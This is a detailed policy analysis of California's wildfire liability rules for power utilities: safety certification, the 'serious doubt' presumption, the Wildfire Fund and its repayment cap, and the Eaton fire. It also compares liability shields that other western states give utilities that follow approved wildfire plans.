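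The second answer is better where the weather was foreseeable. Dry autumn winds are common in California, and they raise the chance of a fire and the damage it does, so on Hand's reasoning they call for more care. If the commission also treats them as a reason to pass fire costs on to customers, a utility saves less by preparing for them. Allowing for weather makes more sense when conditions went beyond what a reasonable utility would have planned for. PG&E reads the provision more broadly, as letting the commission approve costs caused by outside factors, regardless of what it decides about prudence.

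### Earning the certificate

A utility can improve its position before any fire starts by obtaining a safety certification. Under section 8389, as the California Legislature enacted it, the utility has to document that it:

- has an approved wildfire mitigation plan and is carrying it out;
- is in good standing, for which it is enough to have agreed to implement the findings of its latest safety culture assessment;
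- has a safety committee on its board, whose members have relevant experience, and reports to the commission on safety at board level;
- ties executives' incentive pay to measurable safety results;
- limits guaranteed cash in new executive contracts and holds back long-term pay for at least three years.

The rules on executive pay are unusually detailed for a safety law. For example, a utility may cancel all executive incentive pay if it causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone. Under the California Public Utilities Code, a state office now approves these pay structures.

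Most of the engineering detail is in the mitigation plan, which must list and rank the utility's fire risks and explain how the utility will inspect lines, manage vegetation, strengthen equipment and decide when to cut the power in dangerous weather. The public can comment before the state approves the plan. Each year, an independent evaluator, whom the utility hires from a state list, reports on whether the utility followed the plan and funded all the work in it.

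The certificate lasts twelve months, and a utility that applies for renewal in time keeps its old one until officials decide. The utility also files quarterly progress reports, which the state audits if it has reason to doubt them. Under the 2019 text, a utility reports on a calendar year's work about three months after the year ends, and the state then has eighteen months to finish its full compliance review. So a utility can hold a valid certificate when a fire starts even though the state hasn't finished checking whether it did the previous year's work.

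Certification therefore covers a company's plans, management and incentives more closely than the condition of its lines. Under Geistfeld's test, it should replace only part of a later judgment of the utility's conduct. The state examines how a utility looks for dangerous trees but cannot examine each tree, so a certificate that conclusively proved reasonable conduct would cover far more than anyone had checked.

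### What "serious doubt" does

The Legislature instead made the certificate create a rebuttable presumption that the utility acted reasonably. A utility without a certificate must prove that its conduct was more likely than not reasonable, as all utilities had to before 2019. If the utility has one, the commission must treat its conduct as reasonable unless a party to the case creates "serious doubt" about it. The presumption then ends, and the utility must dispel the doubt and prove that it acted reasonably.

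| Evidence before the commission | Certified utility | Uncertified utility |
|---|---|---|
| The utility proves that its conduct was reasonable | Recovers its costs | Recovers its costs |
| The utility cannot prove it, but nobody raises serious doubt | Recovers its costs | Does not recover them |
| Somebody raises serious doubt, and the utility cannot dispel it | Does not recover them | Does not recover them |

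The certificate changes the result only in the middle row, for example when an old record is missing or a tree burned so completely that nobody can tell whether it had been rotten. For a utility with strong evidence of care, the certificate mainly makes the case shorter and the outcome easier to predict.

How many cases fall in the middle row depends on how much evidence amounts to serious doubt, which the statute does not define. The term probably sets a higher bar than the weakest presumptions in ordinary litigation. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications reports that the governor's office compared the presumption to one that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission uses. PG&E quotes that agency's statement that its presumption "is not easily refuted" and says that a mistake visible only in hindsight does not establish imprudence. Even if that is true, a challenger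 in California does not have to establish imprudence, only to raise a serious doubt, and the utility must then prove that it acted reasonably. PG&E described its November 2025 application as the first to involve the presumption, so before then California had no ruling on how strong the presumption is.

Fire victims have little reason to do this work, since the commission's decision does not affect what the utility owes them. The job falls mostly to groups that represent customers. They can use the state's investigation of the fire and the independent evaluator's reports, but the utility holds most of the other records. Legislators heard the objection that this would put customers at a disadvantage, and the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications explains that this is why the bill returns the burden to the utility once a challenger raises serious doubt. That helps a challenger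 only after it has found evidence to raise the doubt.

### Who pays into the Wildfire Fund

Even a utility that expects to recover its costs may not have several billion dollars ready for victims. AB 1054 created the Wildfire Fund to supply the money. Shareholders of the three largest utilities put in $7.5 billion at the start and add $300 million a year, and they may not recover either amount from customers. The initial shares were roughly:

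| Utility | Share | Initial contribution |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 64.2% | $4.8 billion |
| Southern California Edison | 31.5% | $2.4 billion |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 4.3% | $0.3 billion |

The California Legislature based the shares on how much land and how many miles of line each utility had in areas of high fire risk, with a reduction for past spending on prevention. The shares resemble insurance premiums in that respect, but a private insurer would charge more if a utility began neglecting its lines, whereas the shares were fixed in 2019. The fund influences how careful utilities are mainly through the repayments it can demand after a fire.

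Customers contribute through a charge on their bills of about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. It replaced a similar charge that they had paid since the state's electricity crisis of 2000–01 and that was due to end after 2021, so it kept bills from falling rather than raising them. The California Department of Water Resources' *60 Day Notice for the 2026 Wildfire Nonbypassable Charge* (2025) puts the yearly total at $902.4 million. That is less than the estimated cost to customers of a downgrade to BB ratings, but the comparison is useful only if the fund prevents such a downgrade. Shareholders and customers were originally meant to contribute about $10.5 billion each. The California State Assembly's *SB 254* (2025), a summary of a later bill, describes ten more years of the customer charge.

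Because Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric agreed to contribute shareholder money, the version of the fund that limits how much utilities must repay took effect. The Legislature's fallback version would only have lent utilities money, all of which they would have had to repay. Separately, the three utilities had to spend $5 billion on fire prevention without the profit shareholders normally earn on such investments.

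### When the fund pays

The fund applies to fires that began on or after 12 July 2019 and that the responsible state agency attributes to a utility. The current California Public Utilities Code also includes fires that a court attributes to a utility, and some cases that end in a settlement. Investigators can usually tell whether a utility caused a fire, because an electrical fire starts at a particular place and leaves evidence such as broken cables or a fallen tree. PG&E accepts the state's conclusion that its cable started the Kincade fire.

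Victims claim against the utility, not the fund. Each year the utility covers the first $1 billion of damages, or the amount of insurance the fund requires it to hold, if that is higher. To recover anything above this, the utility submits settlements and court judgments to the fund's administrator. The administrator checks that each settlement was a reasonable business decision, then reimburses the utility.

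The administrator is stricter about claims from insurers. An insurer that has paid for a burnt house can usually recover the money from the utility through a subrogation claim. The administrator approves a settlement of up to 40% of such a claim unless there are exceptional circumstances. The facts of the claim must justify a higher settlement. If an insurer wins in court, the fund pays the judgment in full. The settlement rule shifts some of the loss onto insurers, and perhaps eventually onto people who buy home insurance, without reducing a homeowner's own claim.

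After resolving the claims and collecting from its insurers and anyone else at fault, the utility asks the commission to rule on its conduct. The commission's staff should produce a proposed decision within twelve months, or eighteen with good cause. If the conduct was reasonable, the utility can charge customers for damages that neither insurance nor the fund covered, and it doesn't have to repay the fund. If the commission disallows some of the costs, shareholders bear those that neither insurance nor the fund covered and repay the fund for those it did, up to a cap.

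### How the repayment cap works

Section 3292 caps repayments at 20% of the utility's transmission and distribution equity rate base. This is the value of the shareholder-financed part of its power lines, substations and related equipment, on which the commission lets shareholders earn a return. In 2019 the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications reported caps of about $2.1 billion for PG&E, $2.2 billion for Edison and $692 million for San Diego Gas & Electric, using averages for 2016 to 2018.

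The cap limits a utility's total repayments over three calendar years. Under the California Wildfire Fund's *Appendix 1*, the administrator each year takes 20% of the equity rate base and subtracts what the utility has repaid, or still owes, for costs disallowed in that period. A utility with a $2 billion cap that repaid $1.5 billion last year could owe at most another $500 million this year. Once all the large utilities join a new account within the fund, a 2025 amendment to the California Public Utilities Code's *§ 3292* will change the calculation to use the year the fire started and group fires by their starting dates.

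A utility loses the cap if it had no valid safety certification on the day the fire started. (The 2019 text left the relevant date unclear, and an amendment specified it.) It also loses the cap if the fund's administrator finds that the utility's actions or omissions showed "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others". This is close to the test for punitive damages, so a certified utility can be badly negligent and still keep its cap.

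The cap applies only to repayments to the fund. A utility that fails to recover its uninsured costs below the $1 billion threshold must also bear them. For the Kincade fire, PG&E had $430 million of insurance, which left $570 million uninsured below the threshold.

### One fire under different findings

Suppose a utility has an equity rate base of $10 billion, so its cap is $2 billion, and it has repaid nothing recently. One of its lines starts a fire in a strong wind. The claims come to $6 billion, all in one year. The utility's insurance pays $600 million, which leaves $400 million of uninsured damages below the threshold, and the fund pays the remaining $5 billion. (Legal fees, interest and repairs are left out.)

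In the first version, the utility is certified and nobody raises serious doubt about its conduct. The commission allows all of the costs, so customers pay the $400 million through their rates and the utility repays nothing to the fund.

In the second, a consumer group shows that an inspector had reported a worn hook on the line ten months earlier and that the utility kept postponing the repair. This raises serious doubt, which the utility cannot dispel. The commission attributes some of the damage to the wind and disallows 60% of the costs. Shareholders bear $240 million of the uninsured damages. Sixty per cent of the fund's $5 billion is $3 billion, but the cap limits the repayment to $2 billion, so shareholders lose $2.24 billion in total.

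In the third version, the utility acts the same way but has no certificate. The commission again disallows 60%, and without a cap the utility has to repay the full $3 billion. Shareholders lose $3.24 billion. The table also includes the result if the commission disallowed everything.

| Utility and finding | Paid to claimants | Utility's insurance | Shareholders | Customers' rates | Wildfire Fund |
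|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, all costs allowed | $6bn | $0.6bn | $0 | $0.4bn | $5bn |
| Certified, 60% disallowed | $6bn | $0.6bn | $2.24bn | $0.16bn | $3bn |
| Certified, all disallowed | $6bn | $0.6bn | $2.4bn | $0 | $3bn |
| Uncertified, 60% disallowed | $6bn | $0.6bn | $3.24bn | $0.16bn | $2bn |
| Uncertified, all disallowed | $6bn | $0.6bn | $5.4bn | $0 | $0 |

An uncertified utility would also owe the fund nothing, as in the first row, if it proved that its conduct was reasonable.

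Claimants receive $6 billion in every row. A family that lost an uninsured house worth $800,000 can claim that amount from the utility whether or not the utility had a certificate or postponed the repair. Section 451.1 states that it does not affect any civil action, so the presumption of reasonable conduct does not apply in the family's lawsuit. The commission's ruling may come years after the payment. For example, PG&E filed its application for the 2019 Kincade fire in November 2025.

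The family is still at risk if the fund runs out, because the state has no duty to add to it and the family would be left with a claim against a utility that might be insolvent. The family's rights could also change, though the wildfire proposal that the California State Assembly (2026) set out in August 2026 would leave survivors' property, death and serious injury claims unchanged. It would also reject a proposed cap on non-economic damages, which cover losses such as pain and distress.

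Customers also supply part of the money in the fund's column. If shareholders and customers contribute equally over the fund's life, customers of the three utilities supply about $2.5 billion of the $5 billion in the first row. Shareholders supply the other half, including shareholders of utilities not involved in the fire. The statute directs the administrator to use the utilities' contributions first where practicable, which affects when customers' money is spent.

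The certificate saves shareholders $1 billion if the commission disallows 60% of the costs and $3 billion if it disallows all of them, so almost any utility would want to keep it. But a certified utility's losses soon level off. Shareholders lose only another $160 million if the commission disallows all the costs instead of 60%. If the fire had caused $12 billion of damage instead of $6 billion, a 60% finding would still cost them $2.24 billion, and the fund would absorb the whole increase. If the commission ruled on a second fire within the same three years, a certified utility that had already reached its cap would repay nothing for it, unless the administrator found conscious or willful disregard of safety.

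## What California's wildfire rule has done since 2019

California's legislators meant the Wildfire Fund to provide extra insurance for about ten years while utilities made their lines safer, according to *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), a hearing background paper by the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee. If the plan is working, utilities should by now be starting fewer destructive fires, and the fund should have enough money to cover those that still occur. The plan also relied on the safety certificate to separate careful utilities from careless ones.

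### Fewer ignitions, but not clearly fewer disasters

Between 2011 and 2020, the power lines of privately owned utilities started about 9% of California's wildfires each year, but 36% of its most destructive ones. The utilities commission attributes about 6% of fires from 2022 to 2024 to power lines and electrical equipment, according to a summary by the law firm Nossaman, *Key Takeaways From The California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report* (2026).

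Utilities' share of fires can fall without any power line becoming safer. If they start 90 of 1,000 fires one year and 90 of 1,500 another year, their share drops from 9% to 6%. The two figures being compared may also cover different equipment, and the earlier period includes the first year and a half of the new law.

PG&E told investors that the ignitions it must report to the commission had fallen by more than 35% so far in 2025, according to MarketBeat's summary in *Pacific Gas & Electric Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It also said it was on track for a third straight year with no structures destroyed in areas of high fire risk. Counts are better evidence than a share, but these figures come from the company and cover only one utility.

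The area burned varies too much from year to year to show what the rule has done. Fires of all causes had burned 77,925 acres in California by 15 July 2024 and 201,295 acres by the same date in 2025, according to a draft bill from the California Legislature (2025). The number of fires rose by 16%, from 3,629 to 4,195, but the area burned more than doubled after severe drought and winds of up to 100 miles per hour in January 2025. A single ignition can also dominate the figures for years. The Dixie fire, which started in July 2021 when a tree fell on PG&E's wires, burned more than 963,000 acres and was the state's second-largest wildfire, according to Reuters.

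Seven years is also too short to measure the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that before 2019 utilities had a 20% chance each year of starting a catastrophic fire, and the law cut that chance to 10%. Even with this large improvement, the chance of at least one such fire in seven years would be 52%, compared with 79% without it. So one catastrophic fire since 2019 is only weak evidence that the law failed, and seven years without one would have been only modest evidence that it worked.

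Even a clear fall in ignitions would not show that the limit on shareholders' losses caused it. State law has required utilities to file wildfire mitigation plans since 2016, three years before the certificate existed. Shareholders also earn a return on most of what a utility invests in its network, so strengthening lines can be profitable under any liability rule. Utilities also face separate penalties. PG&E agreed to pay $55 million in a settlement that ended criminal charges over the Kincade fire, and in 2023 the commission proposed a $45 million penalty over the Dixie fire.

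The most effective precautions reduce risk regardless of why a utility takes them. PG&E wants to bury 5,000 miles of line and expects this to cut wildfire risk on those lines by 98% (PG&E, 2026). It also still cuts power in dangerous weather, and reported doing so in July 2026 (PG&E, 2026). A line without current cannot start a fire, however badly maintained, so shut-offs can reduce ignitions without making the equipment safer. They also shift some of the burden of wildfire risk onto the people who lose power.

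Defenders of the law can fairly reply that investors would not have financed so much work so cheaply without it. Testing this would require comparing the three large utilities with similar ones that face the same weather but have no fund or certificate. California's publicly owned utilities are the obvious candidates because they also face no-fault liability, but the comparison would have to allow for differences in terrain and in how they raise money.

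Customers pay for most of these precautions, which can encourage a utility to spend too much. San Diego Gas & Electric wants customers to fund drone inspections at $662 per pole, when other inspections cost between $3 and $18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026). The utility replies that regulators found drones identify safety problems at nearly ten times the rate of ground patrols. On those figures, finding each problem costs roughly four to 22 times as much with drones. That could still be worthwhile if the extra problems are the ones that lead to fires that destroy towns. But a utility has little reason to check whether the inspections are worth the money if it expects customers to pay for them and fears that the commission will call it careless after a fire.

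### A certified utility and an idle line

The Eaton fire began on 7 January 2025 and burned through Altadena, near Los Angeles, killing 19 people and destroying thousands of homes. Investigators concluded that electricity had arced on a Southern California Edison transmission line unused since 1971 (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints*, 2026). In July 2026 Edison's chief executive told investors that "no other viable alternatives have appeared" to explain the fire (Claims Journal, *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire*, 2026).

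Edison was probably certified at the time. The Los Angeles Times puts the most that Edison could have to pay under the 2019 law at $4.3 billion. An uncertified utility has no cap, so the figure assumes that Edison's certificate was in force on 7 January. (The cap has nearly doubled since 2019, as Edison's equity rate base has grown.)

Yet the Los Angeles Times, citing state documents, reported in *Facing protests, Newsom drops most of plan limiting utility wildfire liabilities* (2026) that in the four years before the fire Edison did not do hundreds of millions of dollars of work that regulators had approved on its ageing transmission lines. That work may not have involved the idle line, so the report does not prove that doing it would have prevented the fire. But it suggests that a utility could hold a certificate while leaving a large part of its approved maintenance undone.

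The idle line better illustrates the problem with the first premise, that the standard includes the precautions that matter. Regulators had wanted Edison and other utilities to remove abandoned lines but backed down when the utilities objected, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the state left out a precaution it had already identified. The Kincade fire also started on unused equipment, which makes two of the three fires whose losses the fund is tracking. Removing or isolating such equipment seems an obvious requirement, and its cost is easier to estimate than the cost of inspecting every tree.

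Edison denies negligence and has sued Los Angeles County, the county's fire and sheriff's departments, the city of Pasadena and local water companies, arguing that their negligence caused a significant part of the damage. This is a plausible argument about how far the fire spread. It is less relevant to whether Edison acted reasonably before the ignition, though it could affect how much of the cost the commission allows.

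Regulators have mostly defended the certification system. In its January 2026 report, as summarised by Nossaman, the commission blamed the rise in catastrophic fires mainly on climate change, building in dangerous places and overgrown forests, and concluded that the law on approving mitigation plans needs no further changes for now. However, the state office that issues the certificates has found that some utilities give safety too little weight in executives' pay, one of the few certification requirements that an official can check entirely on paper.

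The California Earthquake Authority, which administers the fund, wants to keep the certificate but add to it. *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) includes among the Authority's options a minimum weight for safety in executive pay and a standard of tolerable risk that would be binding when the state decides what a utility owes. Another option is a confidential system for reporting hazards, with legal protection for those who report. This addresses the problem of the chemical company that keeps its tests of the tank seals secret. It would reveal more hazards, but the protection would have to exclude a utility that reported a danger and then left it in place.

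The Eaton fire can show which questions the certifier did not ask or did not insist on, but one fire cannot show whether certificates generally go to careful utilities. A certified utility can have a fire despite taking good care, and an uncertified one can avoid fires by luck. Even a full comparison would have only 21 annual records, from three utilities over seven years, and enough of them would have to be from years without a certificate.

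### The fund against the Eaton claims

The Wildfire Fund can cope with fires on the scale of the Kincade and Dixie fires. The California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee estimates PG&E's total liabilities at about $1.3 billion for Kincade and $2.2 billion for Dixie. The fund pays only the part above $1 billion for each fire. By the end of September 2025, it had paid out $674 million for the two, according to PG&E's *2025 Dixie Kincade FAQs* (2025).

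The Eaton fire is far larger, with damage estimated at tens of billions of dollars. In May 2026 the fund had just over $14 billion. If valid claims come to $30 billion, Edison's insurance would cover the first $1 billion and the fund would pay $14 billion, leaving $15 billion to find elsewhere, less whatever utilities and customers pay into the fund in the meantime. A shortfall would matter to shareholders as well as victims, because under the 2019 design a careless utility could not count on the repayment cap for damages the fund had no money to pay.

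The number of claims is still growing. At the end of 2025 Edison faced about 1,500 lawsuits from 20,000 plaintiffs. By the third quarter of 2026 it faced about 2,000 from 38,000 plaintiffs, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*. Edison also runs a programme that pays people who prefer not to sue. By 30 October it had offered about $1.1 billion to more than 8,000 claimants and paid more than $625 million, as T&D World reported in *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026). People had accepted nearly 80% of the offers. Many victims have therefore received money within two years, without anyone deciding whether Edison was careful. Separating compensation from the question of fault has this advantage only as long as somebody can fund the payments.

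In September 2025 the Legislature responded with SB 254, which extends the fund by ten years, to 2045. If all three large utilities take part, customers will contribute up to $9 billion more and shareholders another $9 billion. The law changes how the utilities divide the shareholders' half to better reflect risk, making their contributions slightly more like insurance premiums. It also limits the profits hedge funds can make by buying insurers' claims against a utility at a discount. An insurer that wants to sell a claim must first offer it to the utility, which has 30 days to accept the same terms. A tougher draft bill in July would have stopped insurers from recovering more than 40% of what they had paid.

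Even with the extra money, the fund may be too small. Its administrator calculated that the fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026). That is twice what SB 254 would raise. The remaining 25% chance of running out within 20 years is equivalent to about 1.4% a year, if the risk is the same every year.

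The law has had mixed success with investors. Edison has avoided a bankruptcy like the one PG&E entered in 2019, and its profit rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025, the year of the fire. But PG&E still described an investment-grade credit rating as a goal in October 2026, seven years after the state passed the law partly to restore one. Claims Journal's *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (2026) reports Edison's warning that a downgrade to junk status would cost its customers hundreds of millions of dollars. Edison wants further limits on its liability, so it has a reason to make the warning sound urgent, but the warning is consistent with the Legislative Analyst's Office's 2019 estimate.

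Between 2019 and 2024 the commission let utilities charge customers about $40 billion for wildfire prevention and liability. In 2024 wildfire costs made up about 27% of the revenue PG&E collected from customers, and about 17% for each of the other two utilities. Liability accounts for about $10 of the average monthly household bill, and prevention for rather more. The state's residential electricity rates were the seventh highest in the country in 2019 and are now the second highest. Abolishing the 2019 rule would not remove all these costs, because somebody would still have to trim trees and pay for burnt houses. The hope that a few years of investment would make the fund unnecessary now looks too optimistic.

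### Proposals to change who is liable

SB 254 also required the study that the California Earthquake Authority delivered in April 2026. One option in the study is to amend the state constitution to end inverse condemnation for utility wildfires, which would revive the negligence rule that the Legislature rejected in 2019. Mondaq's *Looking Ahead At California's Shifting Wildfire Liability Landscape* (2026) notes that the amendment would bring California into line with the rest of the country. It would need voter approval and would face fierce opposition.

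Another option would end home insurers' subrogation claims against utilities. If a fire destroyed an $800,000 house and the insurer paid the owner $600,000, the utility would then owe only the remaining $200,000. The study estimates that this change alone would cut utilities' settlement payments by 35% to 40%. The owner would still receive the same amount, but insurers would have to raise the money from their policyholders. Insurers warned that a version of the proposal could raise premiums by as much as 50%.

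The options differ in whether they reward careful conduct:

| Option | Would a careless utility gain? | Who would bear more of the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Require proof of negligence | Only if victims cannot prove carelessness | Owners of burnt property and their insurers |
| End subrogation | Yes | Home insurers and their policyholders |
| Limit living expenses and damages for pain and distress | Yes | Victims |
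| End punitive damages | Yes, and a careful one would gain nothing | Victims of the worst conduct |
| Enlarge the fund | Yes, if its losses are above the repayment cap | Whoever pays in |
| Provide state insurance or a state guarantee | It depends on the premiums and repayment terms | Probably taxpayers as well as customers |

Only the first is a reasonable-conduct rule, and it makes victims pay for the fires that careful utilities start. Most of the others would only reduce what utilities pay for fires. This reduction might do little harm to safety when a fire is so large that a careless utility has already reached its cap, because the savings then go mainly to the fund. But a utility that expects to owe 35% less for smaller fires has less reason to prevent them.

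The commission's own report instead proposes a broader "Catastrophe Fund" that would also compensate people harmed by disasters that utilities played no part in, with money from local governments, publicly owned utilities and the state. This would spread the cost more widely than electricity bills do, and those bills are a poor way to pay for a disaster because they don't depend on household income. The fund would also weaken the link between a utility's own fires and what it contributes. The commission's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, also supports reconsidering no-fault liability, as Serizawa (2025) wrote in *Protecting Californians from Wildfires*. Customers pay for the damage whenever a utility has been careful, so they can share its interest in smaller claims.

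In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom tried to turn some of these ideas into law, proposing that utilities pay less to insurers, local governments and some survivors. Survivors protested outside the governor's mansion, insurers opposed him, and he settled for a narrower bill, SB 492. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026), the bill would have created a voluntary programme with 60 days to validate a claim and a further 30 to make an offer. It would also have banned private equity firms from investing in wildfire claims and denied utility chief executives their bonuses in years when their companies caused fatal fires.

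Utilities complained that the bill did too little for them, and it failed on 1 September when the Assembly declined to vote on it. Edison's share price rose by nearly 9% that day. Investors apparently preferred no law to one that might satisfy legislators without reducing what utilities owe.

By late November nothing had replaced it. Newsom had asked the commission for another assessment, and the commission called the present system "not sustainable", as Taylor reported in *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails*. PG&E cut $2 billion from its 2027 investment plans, blamed the lack of a new law, and warned that it might delay connecting new housing. Xavier Becerra will inherit the dispute when he becomes governor in January 2027.

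### No final ruling on the presumption

As of late November 2026, no final commission decision appears to have applied the 2019 rule's presumption of reasonable conduct. The rule has therefore not faced its central test, which is whether the commission can use it to tell prudent conduct from careless conduct after a real disaster. The commission has let Edison charge customers for most of the cost of the Woolsey fire, but that fire started in 2018, before the new rule. In June 2026 an administrative law judge proposed a decision in another catastrophic wildfire case (Haga, 2026), but the application in that case predates the November 2025 application that PG&E describes as the first to involve the presumption.

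In November 2026, a judge issued a proposed decision on PG&E's application, which covers the Kincade and Dixie fires. The decision would make customers pay $1.7 billion, on top of what PG&E has already drawn from the fund, according to Van Derbeken in *Ratepayers on the hook for $1.7 billion unpaid bill*. PG&E had originally asked to charge them about $1.9 billion. The judge rejected consumer groups' argument that PG&E was negligent. The proposed decision has no legal effect unless the commissioners approve it, and they could vote as early as December.

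If they do, the reasons will matter more than the amount, because the ruling would show what the certificate is worth only if the commission found the evidence inconclusive and decided for PG&E because nobody had raised serious doubt. A critic might suspect the commissioners are sympathetic to utilities, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote in November that the commission was "oriented toward protecting utilities from wildfire liabilities". The commission's spokesperson says it reviews utilities' requests thoroughly and in public, and disallows costs the evidence does not support.

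The delay is a weakness whatever the commissioners decide. A December 2026 ruling on the Kincade fire would come more than seven years after it. The managers who decided in 2019 how to maintain that line may have left long before shareholders learn whether they must pay the fire's costs. Executives will respond more to faster penalties, such as lost bonuses, than to a finding their successors will have to deal with.

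Edison will eventually face the same kind of proceeding over the Eaton fire, and its case looks harder. Consumer groups can already point to the idle line and the maintenance Edison had not done, which may well be enough to raise serious doubt and end the presumption. The certificate's main value would then be the $4.3 billion cap. Prosecutors are still investigating what the company did before the fire, and Edison could also lose the cap if evidence emerges that it consciously disregarded people's safety.

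## Laws under which compliance limits the victims' own claims

A wildfire victim's claim in California does not depend on whether the utility was careful, but in many other western states a utility can weaken or defeat the claim if it followed an approved plan. Eight states limited utilities' wildfire liability in 2025, according to an insurers' association cited in KNAU's *Insurers say Arizona's wildfire mitigation plans are not enough* (2026). Federal law protects sellers of anti-terrorism products and makers of emergency vaccines in related ways, and several states protect companies that suffer data breaches.

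### The Oregon verdicts

Strong winds drove fires across Oregon over the Labor Day weekend of 2020, killing 11 people and destroying more than 3,000 buildings. PacifiCorp, a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway, had left its power lines on despite warnings of extreme fire risk, and live wires fell in wooded areas. In 2023 a jury found PacifiCorp grossly negligent (extremely careless) over four of the fires, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). The finding applied to a class of property owners, and later juries decided how much individual members should receive.

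In February 2026 one jury awarded $305 million to 16 people, or about $19 million each, according to the Associated Press's *Oregon jury orders PacifiCorp to pay $305M to wildfire victims* (2026). Awards to 201 plaintiffs eventually reached $1.25 billion, an average of $6.2 million. Few houses cost that much, so much of the money was probably for distress and punishment.

PacifiCorp may never have to pay the damages. In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the 2023 verdict because the trial judge had told jurors they could assume that the evidence applied to every class member, even though some of the fires were more than a hundred miles apart. The Santiam Canyon fire, which destroyed about 1,500 buildings, was a particular problem because a fire started by lightning was burning nearby. KLCC's *PacifiCorp wins victory in Oregon wildfire lawsuit* (2026) reports that the appeal court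 said the victims had no "single, unified theory of causation" for the canyon. The state forestry department concluded that embers from another fire had started 12 of 19 fires there. It blamed power lines for the other seven, but found that people had put those out before they fed the larger fires. The victims' lawyers call the department's report flawed. Tracing a fire to a power line is usually easy, but it gets much harder when several fires merge.

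The Oregon Supreme Court heard the case on 3 November 2026, and many justices seemed to doubt that the instruction had confused the jury. On 20 November the court widened its review to every error PacifiCorp alleges, with further written arguments due in early 2027. If the victims win, the company could owe tens of billions of dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026).

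Utilities can fairly complain that litigation like this hurts a company long before the final outcome is known. PacifiCorp had to post bonds while it appealed, which strained its cash flow. In February 2026 it announced that it would sell its Washington state assets for $1.9 billion to steady its finances, according to the Associated Press' *Oregon appellate ruling in PacifiCorp case could jeopardize $1 billion* (2026). It had also agreed to pay more than $2 billion to settle other claims from the 2020 fires. Its insurance bill had already risen from $10 million to $125 million in a year, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) reported when Utah was considering more protection for utilities.

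The jury found that PacifiCorp had failed to take an obvious precaution. If it was right, a rule that protected only reasonable conduct would not have helped the company. Most of the new laws go further, by moving part of the judgment about what is reasonable from juries to whoever approves the plan.

### What an approved plan is worth

The Montana Legislature's *HB 490* (2025) stays closest to ordinary negligence. It rules out strict liability and requires the claimant to prove that the utility took less care than a reasonable utility would have in a similar position. A utility that substantially followed its approved plan where the fire started gets a rebuttable presumption that it acted reasonably. The presumption may rarely change the result, as in other negligence suits.

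Utah's *Wildland Fire Planning and Cost Recovery Amendments* (2020) give utilities more protection. A court hearing a claim for property damage or firefighting costs cannot find a utility negligent if its wildfire plan identified and addressed the cause of the fire and the utility had finished the planned work where the fire began. *The fires next time*, a survey by the law firm McDermott, notes that several other states have copied parts of this law.

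The Wyoming Legislature's *HB0192* (2025) requires the claimant to prove that a failure to comply substantially with the plan caused her loss, or that the utility acted with gross negligence, malice or criminal intent. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2201* (2025) may protect a utility even when it was grossly negligent, because a utility that complies with its approved plan "is deemed to meet the standard of care" unless its misconduct was wilful, intentional or reckless.

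| State | Who approves a large private utility's plan | Effect of following the plan | What defeats the protection | Limits on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Public service commission | Presumption of reasonable conduct | Other evidence of carelessness | Nothing for distress without injury or death |
| Utah | Public service commission | No finding of negligence | A cause the plan did not address, or unfinished work where the fire began | Distress capped at $100,000, or $450,000 for people with physical injuries |
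| Wyoming | Public service commission | No liability for ordinary negligence | Gross negligence, malice, criminal intent, or conduct the plan did not cover | Nothing for distress without injury or death |
| Arizona | State forester | Utility meets the standard of care | Wilful, intentional or reckless misconduct | Punitive damages only for bodily injury, on strong proof of extreme misconduct |

Idaho's law is hard to classify. The Idaho Legislature's *Wildfire Standard of Care Act* (2025) gives a utility a rebuttable presumption that it was not negligent if it reasonably implemented its approved plan with respect to the cause of the fire. This resembles Montana's rule, but another section provides that the approved plan "shall establish the electric corporation's duty" to the public. If the plan defines the whole duty, evidence that a careful utility would have done more is irrelevant, and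 a claimant can only dispute how well the utility carried out the plan. An Idaho court will have to decide how the two sections fit together.

### Precautions missing from the plan

Any law that defers to a plan has to deal with the precautions the plan leaves out. Suppose a plan covers trees and poles but does not mention abandoned lines, and an abandoned line starts a fire. In Utah, the utility could not claim that its plan had addressed the cause. Wyoming's protection does not apply to any act or omission that the plan does not cover, so the victims could sue under the ordinary rules. Both states come close to Geistfeld's principle that compliance should replace a court's judgment only on risks the regulator has actually considered. (A utility could weaken this safeguard by drafting broadly. One sentence promising to "review idle equipment periodically" might be enough to cover the line.)

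Arizona has no such safeguard. A claimant there must prove that the utility's failure to comply with its plan caused her loss, which gives utilities a reason to write short plans with few specific commitments. If a plan commits the utility to inspecting a given line each spring, for example, a claimant could later show that it missed an inspection. The forester's approval also does not guarantee that the utility can charge customers for the work. A more detailed plan could therefore cost shareholders money and expose the utility to more claims, without giving it any more protection than a vague plan would.

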